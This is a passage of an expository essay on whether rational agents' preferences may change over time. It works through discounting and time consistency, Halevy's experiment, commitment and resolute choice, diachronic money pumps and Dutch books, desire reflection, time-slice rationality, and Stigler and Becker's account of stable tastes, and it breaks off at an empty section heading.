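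The agent uses the same rule on both days, so its preferences are time-invariant. But the rule is applied relative to the current day. On Monday it halves both rewards because both are in the future, while on Tuesday it halves only the 15. Bringing both rewards a day closer therefore changes their ranking, which violates stationarity. Because the preferences are time-invariant, they also violate time consistency.

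Whether this agent's preferences have changed depends on how one describes the options. Described by delay, they are the same, since the agent has always preferred 10 immediately to 15 a day later. But it used to prefer 15 on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday, and now it prefers the reverse. The fixed-reward-function model ranks complete outcomes, including their dates, so by that standard the ranking has changed. Strotz describes the person as having a new discount function each day, "the old one shifted forward in time". Shefrin (2025) observes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, and gives the example of someone who puts a task off until tomorrow and then puts it off again.

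Discounting by a constant γ, which economists call exponential, never produces such a reversal. With γ = 0.9, the two rewards are worth 9 and 12.15 on Monday, and 10 and 13.5 on Tuesday. Both values grow by the same factor overnight, so their order stays the same. Impatience alone doesn't make an agent inconsistent either. A very impatient agent with γ = 0.5 values the rewards at 5 and 3.75 on Monday, and at 10 and 7.5 on Tuesday, so it prefers the smaller reward on both days.

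Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A common version divides the reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, delays are measured in days, and the reward of 15 is due one day after the reward of 10. Three days before the smaller reward is due, the rewards of 10 and 15 are worth 2.5 and 3. One day before, they are both worth 5, and on the day itself they are worth 10 and 7.5. The agent's preference reverses as the two curves cross. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experimental psychology suggests that people and other animals often have discount curves that cross like this. The rule that halves everything later is a simplified version that replaces the curve with a single drop, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

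Strotz asked which discount functions would let someone carry out their original spending plan. Suppose a person has $84 to spend over three days and gives each later day half the weight of the current day. The best plan makes the last dollar spent on each day equally valuable after weighting by day. If the utility of spending is its logarithm, this means dividing the money in proportion to the weights. Her weights are 1, ½ and ½, so she plans to spend $42, $21 and $21. The next morning, she has $42 left for two days, and her weights are now 1 and ½. She spends $28 instead of the planned $21, which leaves $14 for the last day.

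An exponential discounter with γ = ½ has weights of 1, ½ and ¼, and plans to spend $48, $24 and $12 over three days. The next morning, she has $36 left and divides it into $24 and $12, as planned. Strotz proved that if the weights depend only on distance from the present, exponential discounting is the only kind that always has this result, because only then does each passing day multiply all the remaining weights by the same number. Pitis's cliff walker also keeps to her plan, even though her discounts vary, because they belong to particular steps of the walk and don't change as those steps come closer.

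The Bellman equation relies on the same property. Everything after the first step enters as γ times V(s′), and V(s′) is what the next day's agent will maximise. With weights of 1, ½, ½ and so on, today's agent gives equal weight to every day from tomorrow onward, but tomorrow's agent will give its first day twice the weight of each later day. Strotz's proof assumes that the utility of each day's spending stays the same whenever the person evaluates it, and that only the weights shift. In the café example, the rewards themselves change, which can make plans inconsistent even with exponential discounting.

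### Halevy's experiment

Many experiments asked people only the Now and Ahead questions, and researchers took a difference between the answers as a sign that people would later abandon their plans. That inference assumes time invariance, which Halevy tested by asking all three questions.

His subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They attended a tutorial every week, so they could collect a later payment without extra trouble. Each question was a list of twelve choices between $100 and a payment a week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in steps of a dollar. The point at which a student switched to the later payment measured how much extra they required to wait a week. The students filled in the lists for Now and Ahead in the first week and the list for Later four weeks afterwards. They also filled in similar lists for $10. Halevy paid a few randomly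 drawn students in each tutorial according to their $100 choices and the rest according to their $10 choices. A coin toss decided whether a student's Ahead or Later answer would count.

The table shows how the 117 students in the main analysis answered on the $100 lists. Two answers count as matching only if the student switched on the same line.

| Properties that hold | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
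| All three | 41 | 35% |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 13% |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 21% |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 10% |
| None | 24 | 21% |

Nobody satisfies exactly two properties, because the theorem makes that impossible. The top two rows show that 48 per cent of the students were time-consistent. Someone who is indifferent between two payments might choose either. Ignoring differences of a single line for this reason raises the figure to about 60 per cent.

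A student might have given the same answer twice to avoid a payment that depended on a coin toss. To check for this, Halevy ran the experiment again with 59 other students. He did not tell them in advance that they would choose again, and he paid them only for their last choices. Of these students, 42 per cent were time-consistent by the strict measure and 56 per cent by the looser one.

These results don't fit the idea that people abandon their plans mainly because they apply an unchanging, present-biased rule. Only 12 of the 61 inconsistent students used the same rule on both dates, and just 3 of those 12 were biased towards the present. Another 25 gave matching Now and Ahead answers, and so passed the usual test, but still changed their minds. On average, the students switched to the later payment at $103.68 for Now, $104.21 for Ahead and $104.92 for Later. Only the difference between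 Now and Later was statistically significant, which suggests that the rule had changed.

A shift in the rule need not be a change in fundamental preferences. Of the 25 students who took the immediate payment on every line of the Now or the Later list, only 4 were time-invariant, and Halevy suggests that many of the others were short of cash on one of the two dates. That would be a change in their circumstances, not in their fundamental preferences. Some economists also object that choices about money are weak evidence of how people choose between pleasures or efforts, since people need not spend money on the day they receive it. Still, the experiment shows that asking people once about the future is not enough to predict whether they will stick to what they say.

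### Commitment and consistent planning

Strotz describes two strategies for people who know that they will depart from their plans. One is precommitment, in which a person removes a future option or attaches a penalty to it. On Monday, the agent that halves the value of everything later values Wednesday's 15 at 7.5 and Tuesday's 10 at 5. It foresees that it will take the 10 on Tuesday, so on Monday it would give up as much as 2.5 to commit itself to waiting for the 15. On Tuesday, when the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is still worth 7.5, it would give up as much as 2.5 to be released from that commitment.

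Strotz saw many examples of precommitment, from Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return to joining the army. He himself gave up interest he could have used by taking his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine. He thought that people who commit themselves should expect to regret it at times, since otherwise the commitment would serve no purpose. In his view, people don't commit themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. The same uncertainty would give the woman in the café good reason to be careful about a year's subscription to the second café.

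The other strategy, consistent planning, is to rule out plans one will later abandon and choose the best of the rest. The corrected café calculation is an example, but the strategy does not always improve the outcome. In the $84 example, the person who gives everything later half weight can foresee that tomorrow she will divide whatever is left two to one. She still does best by spending $42 today, and she ends up with the same $42, $28 and $14 as someone who foresaw nothing. She could get the even split she wants for the last two days only by committing to it in advance.

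### The potential addict

The philosopher Edward McClennen notes in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* that the technical parts of Strotz's article deal mostly with one special case, in which people overvalue the near future. The economist Peter Hammond generalised the problem in 1976 with the example of a potential addict, whose preferences reverse for a different reason. She is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Her first choice is to try it and then stop, her second is to abstain, and her last is to become addicted. But once she has tried the drug, she will prefer to continue.

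A naive chooser picks the best outcome by her current ranking and assumes that she will follow through. She tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, which is the worst of the three outcomes by her original ranking. Her preferences at each moment need not be irrational, but her plan relied on a choice she had every reason to expect she would not make. Strotz calls a person who never notices this about herself a "spendthrift".

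A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She predicts that if she tries the drug she will carry on, so her choice today is between abstaining and addiction, and she abstains. This strategy, Strotz's consistent planning, avoids the worst outcome but also gives up the best one, which is to try the drug and then stop, even though nothing outside her prevents it.

The drawback of sophisticated choice is easiest to see in a milder case from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). At the start of a coffee break, a person prefers watching one television episode to watching none, and none to two. After one episode, she prefers two to one and one to none, but when the break is over she returns to her first ranking. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she foresees that she would watch a second episode and so watches none, even though she prefers one episode to none before,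 during and after the break.

McClennen therefore defends a resolute chooser, who adopts the plan she likes best at the outset and then carries it out. She watches one episode and stops, or tries the drug and stops. But when the time comes to stop, she prefers to carry on. An earlier plan based on preferences she no longer has doesn't seem to be a reason to act against her current ones.

McClennen answers that resolution can benefit the person at every stage. In the television case, both the self who makes the plan and the self who has to stop prefer one episode to none, and sophistication would have given them none. They are like two parties who both gain from cooperating. The argument applies to the potential addict only if, after trying the drug, she still prefers having tried it and stopped to never having tried it. Hammond's story does not include this assumption.

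*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* rejects the comparison between a person's earlier and later selves and people who cooperate. If the two selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to the arrangement. Suppose a farmer takes a break from harvesting and comes back to find that a neighbour has finished the field unasked, hoping for help in return. The farmer might be unkind to refuse, but he would not be failing to pursue his own ends. If the two selves are instead one person, she has changed her mind, and the agreement has no other party.

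The philosopher David Gauthier offers another defence of resolution. He holds that we should judge the rationality of a person's general procedure for making decisions, rather than of each decision, and that keeping to one's resolutions often serves a person better than always choosing the preferred option. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* replies that "better" requires a standard, and that here the standard changes with the person's preferences. After one episode, the viewer's current preferences favour a procedure that permits a second.

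Resolution also has odd consequences when preferences do not change. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Sophisticated choosers know that they will have no reason to drink, so they cannot form the intention and do not get the money. On McClennen's and Gauthier's view, a rational person forms the intention, collects the million and then drinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers find this implausible enough to count against the theory.

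Temptation may not change what a person ultimately wants. The television viewer may want to finish her work all along and lose sight of this for twenty minutes. In that case, stopping after one episode serves her real aims, and justifying it requires no special theory of resolution. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* favours this reading, which would also mean that a fixed reward function underlies her shifting preferences. But the momentary preference can be a more accurate guide to what a person wants than the earlier one. A woman in labour who asks for an epidural, after resolving in advance to do without, may have learned what she really cares about.

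The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people should generally keep to a plan if they would later regret abandoning it. This supports the viewer who stops after one episode, because by the end of her break she will be glad she did. It gives much less support to keeping a plan after a permanent change in preferences.

If the woman whose taste flips were resolute, she would walk to the second café and stay there for good because she had planned to. By her original function, the plan is worth the full 18. But once she arrives, staying is worth only 10 to her, and walking back is worth 18. Her preferences would not change again later to make her glad that she stayed. McClennen's argument from mutual benefit does not give her a reason to stay either, since by her new function she would have done better never to leave the first café.

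## Whether rationality requires preferences to stay the same

Precommitment, consistent planning and resolution are ways of dealing with a change of preference, but they leave open whether a fully rational agent's preferences would change at all. The best-known argument that they would not is that someone whose preferences change may pay to swap one thing for another, then pay again to reverse the swap, and end up with what she started with but less money.

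### Paying twice for the same drink

*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) gives a simple case in which you pay a nickel to trade your banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. You end up with your banana and ten cents less. An unchanging taste for variety might explain these trades, even though they look foolish.

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) closes that loophole by fixing the date of the outcome. A woman gets orange juice from a stand every morning. On Monday she prefers coffee for Wednesday, but on Tuesday she prefers juice for Wednesday. Suppose that on each day the drink she prefers is worth 15 cents more to her than the other, and that the merchant charges 10 cents to change an order.

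| | Order for Wednesday | Paid so far | Gain by that day's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Juice | 0 | – |
| After Monday's swap | Coffee | 10 cents | 15 − 10 = 5 cents |
| After Tuesday's swap | Juice | 20 cents | 15 − 10 = 5 cents |

On Wednesday she drinks the juice she would have got anyway, but she is 20 cents poorer. This is a loss by both Monday's and Tuesday's preferences, since on each day she would rather have the juice without paying the 20 cents. If her ranking had stayed fixed, she would have made both swaps only if she had learned something in between. The example is supposed to show that her change of preference was irrational.

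### What foresight prevents

Each swap is good by the preferences she has when she makes it. If she knows on Monday that she will switch back, she can see that if she pays 10 cents now, she will end up with juice anyway, having paid 20 cents in total, so she refuses. On Tuesday she already has the order she wants and pays nothing. Arntzenius accepts that this reply may work, though he still finds such foreseeable switches "deeply worrying".

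If she does not foresee the change, the merchant can profit only by knowing or guessing something she does not. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of this style of argument, excludes such cases because losing money to someone better informed is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

She may also be unsure whether her preference will last. Suppose Monday is her only chance to order coffee. Judged by her preferences on Monday, the swap gains her 5 cents if her preference lasts and costs her 20 cents if it changes. She should therefore order the coffee if she thinks the chance of a change is below one in five. If her preference then changes, she loses the bet, but it was still reasonable to make.

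But she can still lose money on some offers even when she foresees how her preferences will change. Suppose the standing order is for coffee, and her preferences on the two days are as before. She knows that on Tuesday she will pay 10 cents to change the order to juice. By her Monday preferences, that is 25 cents worse than keeping the coffee order, so on Monday she would pay 20 cents to make the order unchangeable. She then gets coffee on Wednesday, which she could have had for nothing by leaving the order alone on both days. On both days she prefers free coffee to coffee that costs 20 cents.

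*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden, 2013) discusses a larger loss of this kind, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist and knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he signed. If he makes both donations, their effects cancel out. The table ranks the four outcomes from best (1) to worst (4).

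| What he does | Rank at 20 | Rank at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the left only | 1 | 4 |
| Gives nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Gives to both | 3 | 3 |
| Gives to the right only | 4 | 1 |

At 20, signing is better whatever he does at 60, because it moves him from rank 2 to rank 1 or from rank 4 to rank 3. Knowing what he will do at 60 would therefore not change his choice. At 60, giving to the right is better whatever he did at 20, for the same reason. So he gives away the whole inheritance to no effect, although at both ages he would rather have kept it.

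So the foresight reply refutes the original argument but not a weaker claim. A person whose preferences change predictably can lose out by every ranking she ever holds, even if she predicts everything correctly, and stable preferences would have prevented that loss.

Hedden denies that this makes the change irrational. The nobleman's two selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Few people would conclude that either prisoner's preferences are irrational. Finding fault with the nobleman requires saying that he ought not to have made both donations, and in Hedden's view "ought" applies only to decisions a person can make at a given moment. At 20 he cannot decide what he will do at 60 unless he can bind himself. If he could, he would sign the contract and rule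 out the later gift.

One can doubt this restriction, since people criticise a wasted decade without finding a single bad decision in it. But even if the nobleman is irrational in some way, the fault may lie, as Hedden points out, in his inability to bind himself rather than in his change of politics.

### Why cyclic preferences are different

The argument about changing preferences is modeled on the money pump against cyclic preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. She prefers one lump (A) to two (B) and two to three (C), because less sugar is healthier. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three.

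Suppose she has A. An exploiter offers her C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B plus a small fee. She prefers what she gets in each trade, but she ends up with A minus the fee. Foresight stops this version too, because she can see that accepting B will lead to A minus the fee. She likes that less than C, so she keeps C.

The book then puts the offers in a different order:

1. She can pay the fee at once to keep A for good, or go on.
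2. If she goes on, she can take B for good, or go on again.
3. If she goes on again, she chooses between C and A, with no fee.

She would take C at the third step, so her choice at the second is effectively between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the first step is therefore between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, she prefers A minus the fee, so she pays for A when she could have kept it for nothing. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another pump that foresight cannot stop, which relies on the exploiter's persistence.

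The coffee drinker and the woman who paid to make her order unchangeable both pay to prevent a choice they would make later. But the coffee drinker has the same preferences at every step, so the problem can only be her ranking itself. The other woman has a different ranking on each of the two days, and each by itself can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Similarly, if two flatmates shared a standing order, the one who wants coffee might pay the merchant to stop the other from changing it, even though neither has incoherent preferences.

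Hedden also sketches an objection to cyclic preferences that does not involve exploitation. Reasons support a preference for A over B only if there is more reason to want A than to want B. If there is more reason to want A than B, and more to want B than C, there cannot be more reason to want C than A. At least one preference in the cycle must therefore lack support. This objection applies to preferences held on different days only if the reasons have to stay the same.

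### The parallel debate about belief

Philosophers have argued in much the same way about changes of belief. Conditionalisation is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If P₀ gives a person's probabilities before she learns E, and P₁ gives them afterwards, the rule is

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E),

where the right-hand side is the probability she gave to H on the supposition that E is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and the philosopher David Lewis showed that a bookie can make one against anybody who plans to break the rule.

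In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden gives the example of a woman who thinks today that a storm warning tomorrow morning is 50 per cent likely, and that rain in the afternoon is 75 per cent likely if there is a warning. But if the warning comes, she will put the chance of rain at only 65 per cent. A bookie offers her two bets today and will offer a third tomorrow if there is a warning.

| | Warning and rain | Warning, no rain | No warning |
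|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, today | +$25 | −$75 | 0 |
| Bet 2, today | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3, after a warning | −$35 | +$65 | – |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet is exactly fair by the probabilities she has when the bookie offers it. He adds a cent to today's pair and another to tomorrow's bet to make them attractive, and she loses almost $5 whatever happens. Refusing today's bets would not stop her from taking the third tomorrow if the bookie still offered it, so her position is like the nobleman's.

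In 1984, Bas van Fraassen used a similar Dutch book argument to support a principle about future beliefs, which he called reflection. Under this principle, a person should now give a claim H a probability of n, on the supposition that she will later give it that probability. For example, if you know that you will be optimistic about your health after you open your test results, you should be optimistic now.

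David Christensen replied in 1991 that the same trick works on two people. Suppose a wife thinks rain is 60 per cent likely and her husband thinks it is 40 per cent likely. A bookie can sell her a ticket for 55 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and sell him one for the same price that pays $1 if it doesn't. Both think they have a bargain, but together they pay $1.10 for a certain dollar. They would have been better off agreeing, but that does not make either of them irrational. The guaranteed joint loss shows only that their beliefs differ. To conclude that one person's earlier and later beliefs must not differ in this way, one has to assume that people must agree with themselves over time, even though they need not agree with others. Hedden rejects diachronic Dutch books as question-begging for this reason.

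Reflection also has counterexamples. You may know that after a night of drinking you will think you can drive home safely, but this is no reason to think so now. In ten years you will be unsure what you ate this morning, but that should not make you unsure today. Most defenders of Reflection therefore make an exception for cases where you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence.

Conditionalisation has trouble with lost evidence too. In a case Arntzenius devised, a coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, its guardians replace your memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way you can be certain of your route, but once you arrive, you have the same memories you would have if you had come by sea. Although you have learned nothing new about your route, your confidence that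 you came by the mountains should apparently fall to 50 per cent, while conditionalisation would keep it at 100 per cent.

### Desire reflection

Arntzenius proposes a counterpart of reflection for preferences, which he calls desire reflection. Let Des₁(X) be how desirable X is to a person now, all things considered, and Des₂(X) how desirable it will be to her later. The principle is

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)),

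where E₁ is the expected value by her present probabilities. Suppose a holiday is worth 80 to her if the weather is sunny and 20 if it is stormy, with even chances, and that tomorrow's forecast will settle which it will be. The holiday is worth 50 to her today. Tomorrow it will be worth 80 or 20, and the average of these is also 50, so she satisfies the principle.

The woman with the drinks order violates it. On Monday, she values coffee on Wednesday at 15 cents more than juice, but she expects to value it at 15 cents less than juice on Tuesday. Arntzenius allows that units of desire may not be comparable between days, and requires only that some permissible choice of numbers satisfy the equation. No choice does so here, because changing the zero or the unit cannot reverse the order of the two drinks.

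Desire reflection permits some changes in preference. In a footnote, Arntzenius points out that someone may prefer the taste of bananas today and know that she will prefer the taste of oranges tomorrow. She violates the principle only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. Because the principle constrains only what she expects, it also permits a change that takes her completely by surprise, or one that she thought equally likely to go either way by the same amount.

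Arntzenius finds the full principle plausible but argues at length only for a weaker one, that learning new evidence should not by itself lead you to violate it. Suppose a friend starts with your beliefs and utilities, then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you. You should surely follow his advice about what to do. A future self who differs from you only in having learned more is in the friend's position, so you should trust her assessment too.

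This is a good argument, but it depends on the friend having the same utilities. If he wanted different things, you could no longer rely on his advice to get you what you want. The nobleman may well know more about politics at 60 than he did at 20, but his wish to fund the right does not come from that knowledge alone. A proof by Schwarz has the same limit. He derives desire reflection from reflection about beliefs by assuming the person knows that the later desire will be a rational response to new information. Both arguments support stability in what a person ultimately wants only if we assume that stability from the start.

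### Requirements at a moment and plans over time

Hedden's replies to these arguments are part of a general view he calls time-slice rationality. A time-slice is a person at one moment. According to Hedden, the attitudes she ought to have at that moment do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times. He also holds that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss has defended a related view.

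One argument for the view is that being rational means responding sensibly to one's perspective on the world, and that perspective consists of one's present state of mind. Another comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. But what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe about physics depends only on her evidence, not on whether she is the woman from New York. If rationality required people to stay in line with their own past beliefs, what the duplicate should believe would depend on whether she is that woman.

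Hedden has to explain why fickleness seems so irrational. He describes a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new. Hedden agrees that the physicist is irrational, but thinks the fault lies in what the physicist believes at particular moments. On his view, a given body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so for most of the day the physicist must hold beliefs the evidence doesn't support. Someone who always believed what the evidence supported would keep the same beliefs until the evidence changed.

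Doody offers a psychological explanation instead. Suppose that on a game show, one box contains a beach holiday and another a skiing holiday. You put a $50 voucher in the beach box, then come to prefer skiing and take the other box, losing the voucher. This seems irrational. Now suppose that your preference stays the same, but a die roll decides which holiday goes in which box. You put the voucher in the box that probably contains the holiday you want, then learn that the holiday is in the other one. This seems merely unlucky. Doody suggests that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. You could have hidden your change of heart by taking the beach holiday, but you could not have hidden your bad luck. If he is right, the first choice can be irrational because it frustrates something you want at the time, not because your preferences ought to have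 stayed the same.

Other philosophers think that there are requirements of rationality that apply over time. Podgorski (2016) favours a purely diachronic account, on which the norms of rationality govern mental processes. On this account, a change of preference might be irrational because of how it came about, but not merely because the new preference differs from the old one.

Michael Bratman argues that people have too little time and attention to decide everything afresh at each moment, so they settle some questions in advance and build further plans on the answers. Someone who has decided to spend July in Lisbon can rent a flat there and arrange for her sister to visit. She would lose these benefits if she reopened the question every morning. Bratman therefore holds that an intention should resist reconsideration, even though intending to do something does not make a bad plan good.

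Plans can prevent losses even when preferences do not change. Hedden describes someone who cannot rank a diving trip against a safari, even if $50 is added to either one. She puts $50 in the box with the diving ticket and then takes the safari, although she could have had both the safari and the $50. Her preferences were incomplete, but they never changed. If she had chosen a trip before placing the money and kept to her choice, she would have been $50 better off.

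The dispute between Bratman and the time-slice view is narrower than it looks. Doody distinguishes a requirement to follow the plans you made yesterday from a requirement to follow the plans you now believe you made yesterday. The second concerns only your present state of mind, so it is compatible with Hedden's view. If the woman completely forgets her plan to go to Lisbon and stays at home, she violates only the first requirement, and it seems harsh to call her irrational for that. In any case, Bratman wants intentions, rather than preferences, to be stable. The woman can keep to her plan while her enthusiasm for Lisbon varies, and if she comes to dislike the city permanently, she has an ordinary reason to reconsider.

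### The Humean view of ends

Whether the nobleman ought to have kept his politics depends partly on whether reason can judge what people ultimately want. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that it cannot, writing that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines the modern Humean thesis as the view that the only kind of practical rationality is instrumental, which means taking suitable means to one's ends.

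Humeans can still criticise a derived preference that rests on a false belief, such as a preference for a toothpaste that doesn't work. But when someone tires of a mustard that she liked only for its taste, neither her old preference nor her new one serves a further end, so neither can be a bad means to one. A Humean therefore has no grounds for saying either that she ought to have kept the old preference or that she ought to have lost it.

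On one common version of the view, which the encyclopedia calls subjective desire-based, a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires taken together, given what she believes about her circumstances. The nobleman then ought to sign the contract at 20 and give to the right at 60. The theory does not require his desires at the two ages to match.

On a Humean view, a person has a reason to keep a preference only if that reason comes from something else she wants. At 20, the nobleman has a reason to keep his left-wing views, because his older self will spend money against his cause. Someone who hates being a smoker has the same kind of reason to stop liking cigarettes. So instrumental reasons sometimes favour keeping a preference and sometimes favour changing it, and abandoning a goal is not in itself irrational.

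The alternative is a value-based theory, on which people ought to pursue what is worth pursuing, whatever they want. The encyclopedia's example is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press. A desire-based theory implies that he ought to press it, while a value-based theory presumably does not. If what is valuable stays the same, people whose preferences are already correct should keep them, but the madman should change his. So even a value-based theory does not require everyone's preferences to stay the same.

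In a 2015 book, Hedden extends his view of belief to preferences and holds that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational. Anyone who has those preferences would then be rationally required to keep them, but only because everyone would be required to have them. Two people could rationally differ about mustard only if their ultimate preferences were about something else, such as enjoyment, and the same would be true of one person whose taste for mustard changed from one year to the next.

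## Redescribing changing preferences as one fixed function

Economists have used an idea like Hedden's to defend the fixed-reward-function model as a description of people. The idea is that a person's taste in mustard can change while her ultimate preferences stay the same. When someone's tastes seem to change, these economists look for a change in something else, such as her skills, information or bodily state, while keeping the function fixed.

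### Stigler and Becker on music and heroin

Stigler and Becker (1977) took this defence further than most in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which argues that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes". Stigler and Becker suggest that people do not argue about tastes for the same reason that they do not argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The phrase is usually taken to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste.

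Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove directly that tastes do not change, and they ask readers to judge the assumption by how much it explains. In their view, an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has given up on explaining the behaviour, and should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. Milton Friedman, by contrast, had been content to leave the formation of wants to psychologists, as Jacobs (2016) reports in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*.

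People's choices often change when market prices have not, so Stigler and Becker change what the utility function depends on. In their model, a household combines the things it buys with time and skill to produce "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, and gets utility from these rather than directly from its purchases. A commodity's "shadow price" is what it costs the household to produce one more unit.

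Stigler and Becker's main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They write utility as a fixed function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z is everything else. M depends on how long the person listens and on a stock of skill, which they call consumption capital. Past listening and education add to this stock, and a larger stock makes each hour of listening produce more appreciation.

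Suppose a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music, and a few years later she gets two. The shadow price of a unit has fallen from an hour to half an hour, so she consumes more units, as people generally do when a price falls. Whether she also listens for longer depends on how strongly she responds to the lower price. If she goes from 4 units a week to 10, her listening rises from 4 hours to 5, but if she goes only to 6 units, it falls to 3 hours. Someone who saw it rise to 5 hours would probably say she had come to love music more. In the model, young listeners also have an extra reason to listen, because each hour makes later hours more productive. This reason weakens with age, as they have fewer years left to benefit.

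Heroin works the other way round, because each use reduces the capital that produces the commodity, euphoria. Suppose a dose gives a user 4 units of euphoria at first and only 2 later on. If he then settles for 3 units, he needs one and a half doses instead of one. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, but his utility function stays the same. This happens only if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that he gives up little of it as it gets more expensive. Stigler and Becker draw the testable conclusion that taxes and arrests should reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods relatively little, and the use of beneficially addictive ones relatively a lot.

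Stigler and Becker explain advertising and fashion in similar ways. In their account, advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, and fashion is a pursuit of social distinction, which last year's clothes no longer provide. They even reject discounting. They regard it as a change in taste when someone values consumption in 1984 more and more as 1984 approaches, so they hold that stable preferences imply a discount rate of zero. Most users of the fixed-reward-function model allow discounting.

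One objection is that the account only moves the change elsewhere. Jacobs quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who saw little difference between saying that listening changes how well music produces relaxation and saying that it changes the taste for music. Another economist, Joel Sobel, complained that the modeller is free to choose the commodities, the amounts of capital and how the capital produces the commodities.

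Strohmaier and Messerli object on different grounds. Heroin interferes with the brain, and if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if the drug left every fundamental preference unchanged. They make the same point about pregnancy and children growing up. This argument would do little to persuade someone who thinks a preference is just a pattern of choice. Strohmaier and Messerli still think Stigler and Becker's explanations are a useful check on people who see changes of taste everywhere and so could easily miss the role of social distinction in fashion.

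### Which changes count as learning

Another way to keep ultimate preferences fixed is to attribute every change in preference to a change in belief. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examines how much this can explain by comparing three models, each allowing more to change than the last.

Suppose a woman is choosing between an open-air concert, worth 8 to her if she stays dry, and a film, worth 5. Getting wet would reduce the concert's value by 8, and she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain during the concert. Its expected value is therefore 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4, so she prefers the film. By evening she prefers the concert. For each model, the table gives an explanation of this change that the earlier models do not allow.

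| Model | What can change | What happened | Value of the concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | She learns that the rain has passed | 8 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | She decides that forecasters exaggerate, and puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent | 6.4 |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | She stops minding getting wet | 8 |

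Classical conditioning, known as conditionalisation in the debate about belief, covers learning in the strict sense, in which a person discovers a new fact. Under Jeffrey conditioning, a concertgoer's probabilities for rain can shift even though she has discovered no new fact. In both models, a dry concert is worth 8 to her throughout and a wet one is worth 0, so one fixed function covers her preferences in the morning and the evening. If she stops minding the rain, a wet concert also becomes worth 8, and a fixed function over these outcomes cannot represent that change.

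Generalised conditioning still restricts how desires change. As Strohmaier and Messerli state the rule, the woman's new attitude to getting wet affects how desirable she finds every option on which she might get wet, but the concert adds as much to a wet evening or a dry one as it did before. In his earlier article, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, and denies that it follows mechanically from fixed desires and new information.

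Some preference changes are caused by news but do not count as learning. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all interest in social events after reading in a letter that a loved one has died. The letter causes the change, but it gives no reason to think that social events have become a worse way of getting something the person already wanted.

Learning also has to satisfy desire reflection, which requires the expected rises and falls in an option's value to cancel out. Many changes of taste violate this condition. The mustard buyer who knows she will tire of brand A is already certain that its value will fall, so no possible rise offsets the fall, and new information cannot explain it. To keep her function fixed, a modeller has to make the value of a jar depend on how many she has already eaten.

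One can always add details of this kind, but Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's reply to Stigler and Becker that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

### A fixed ranking of changing reasons

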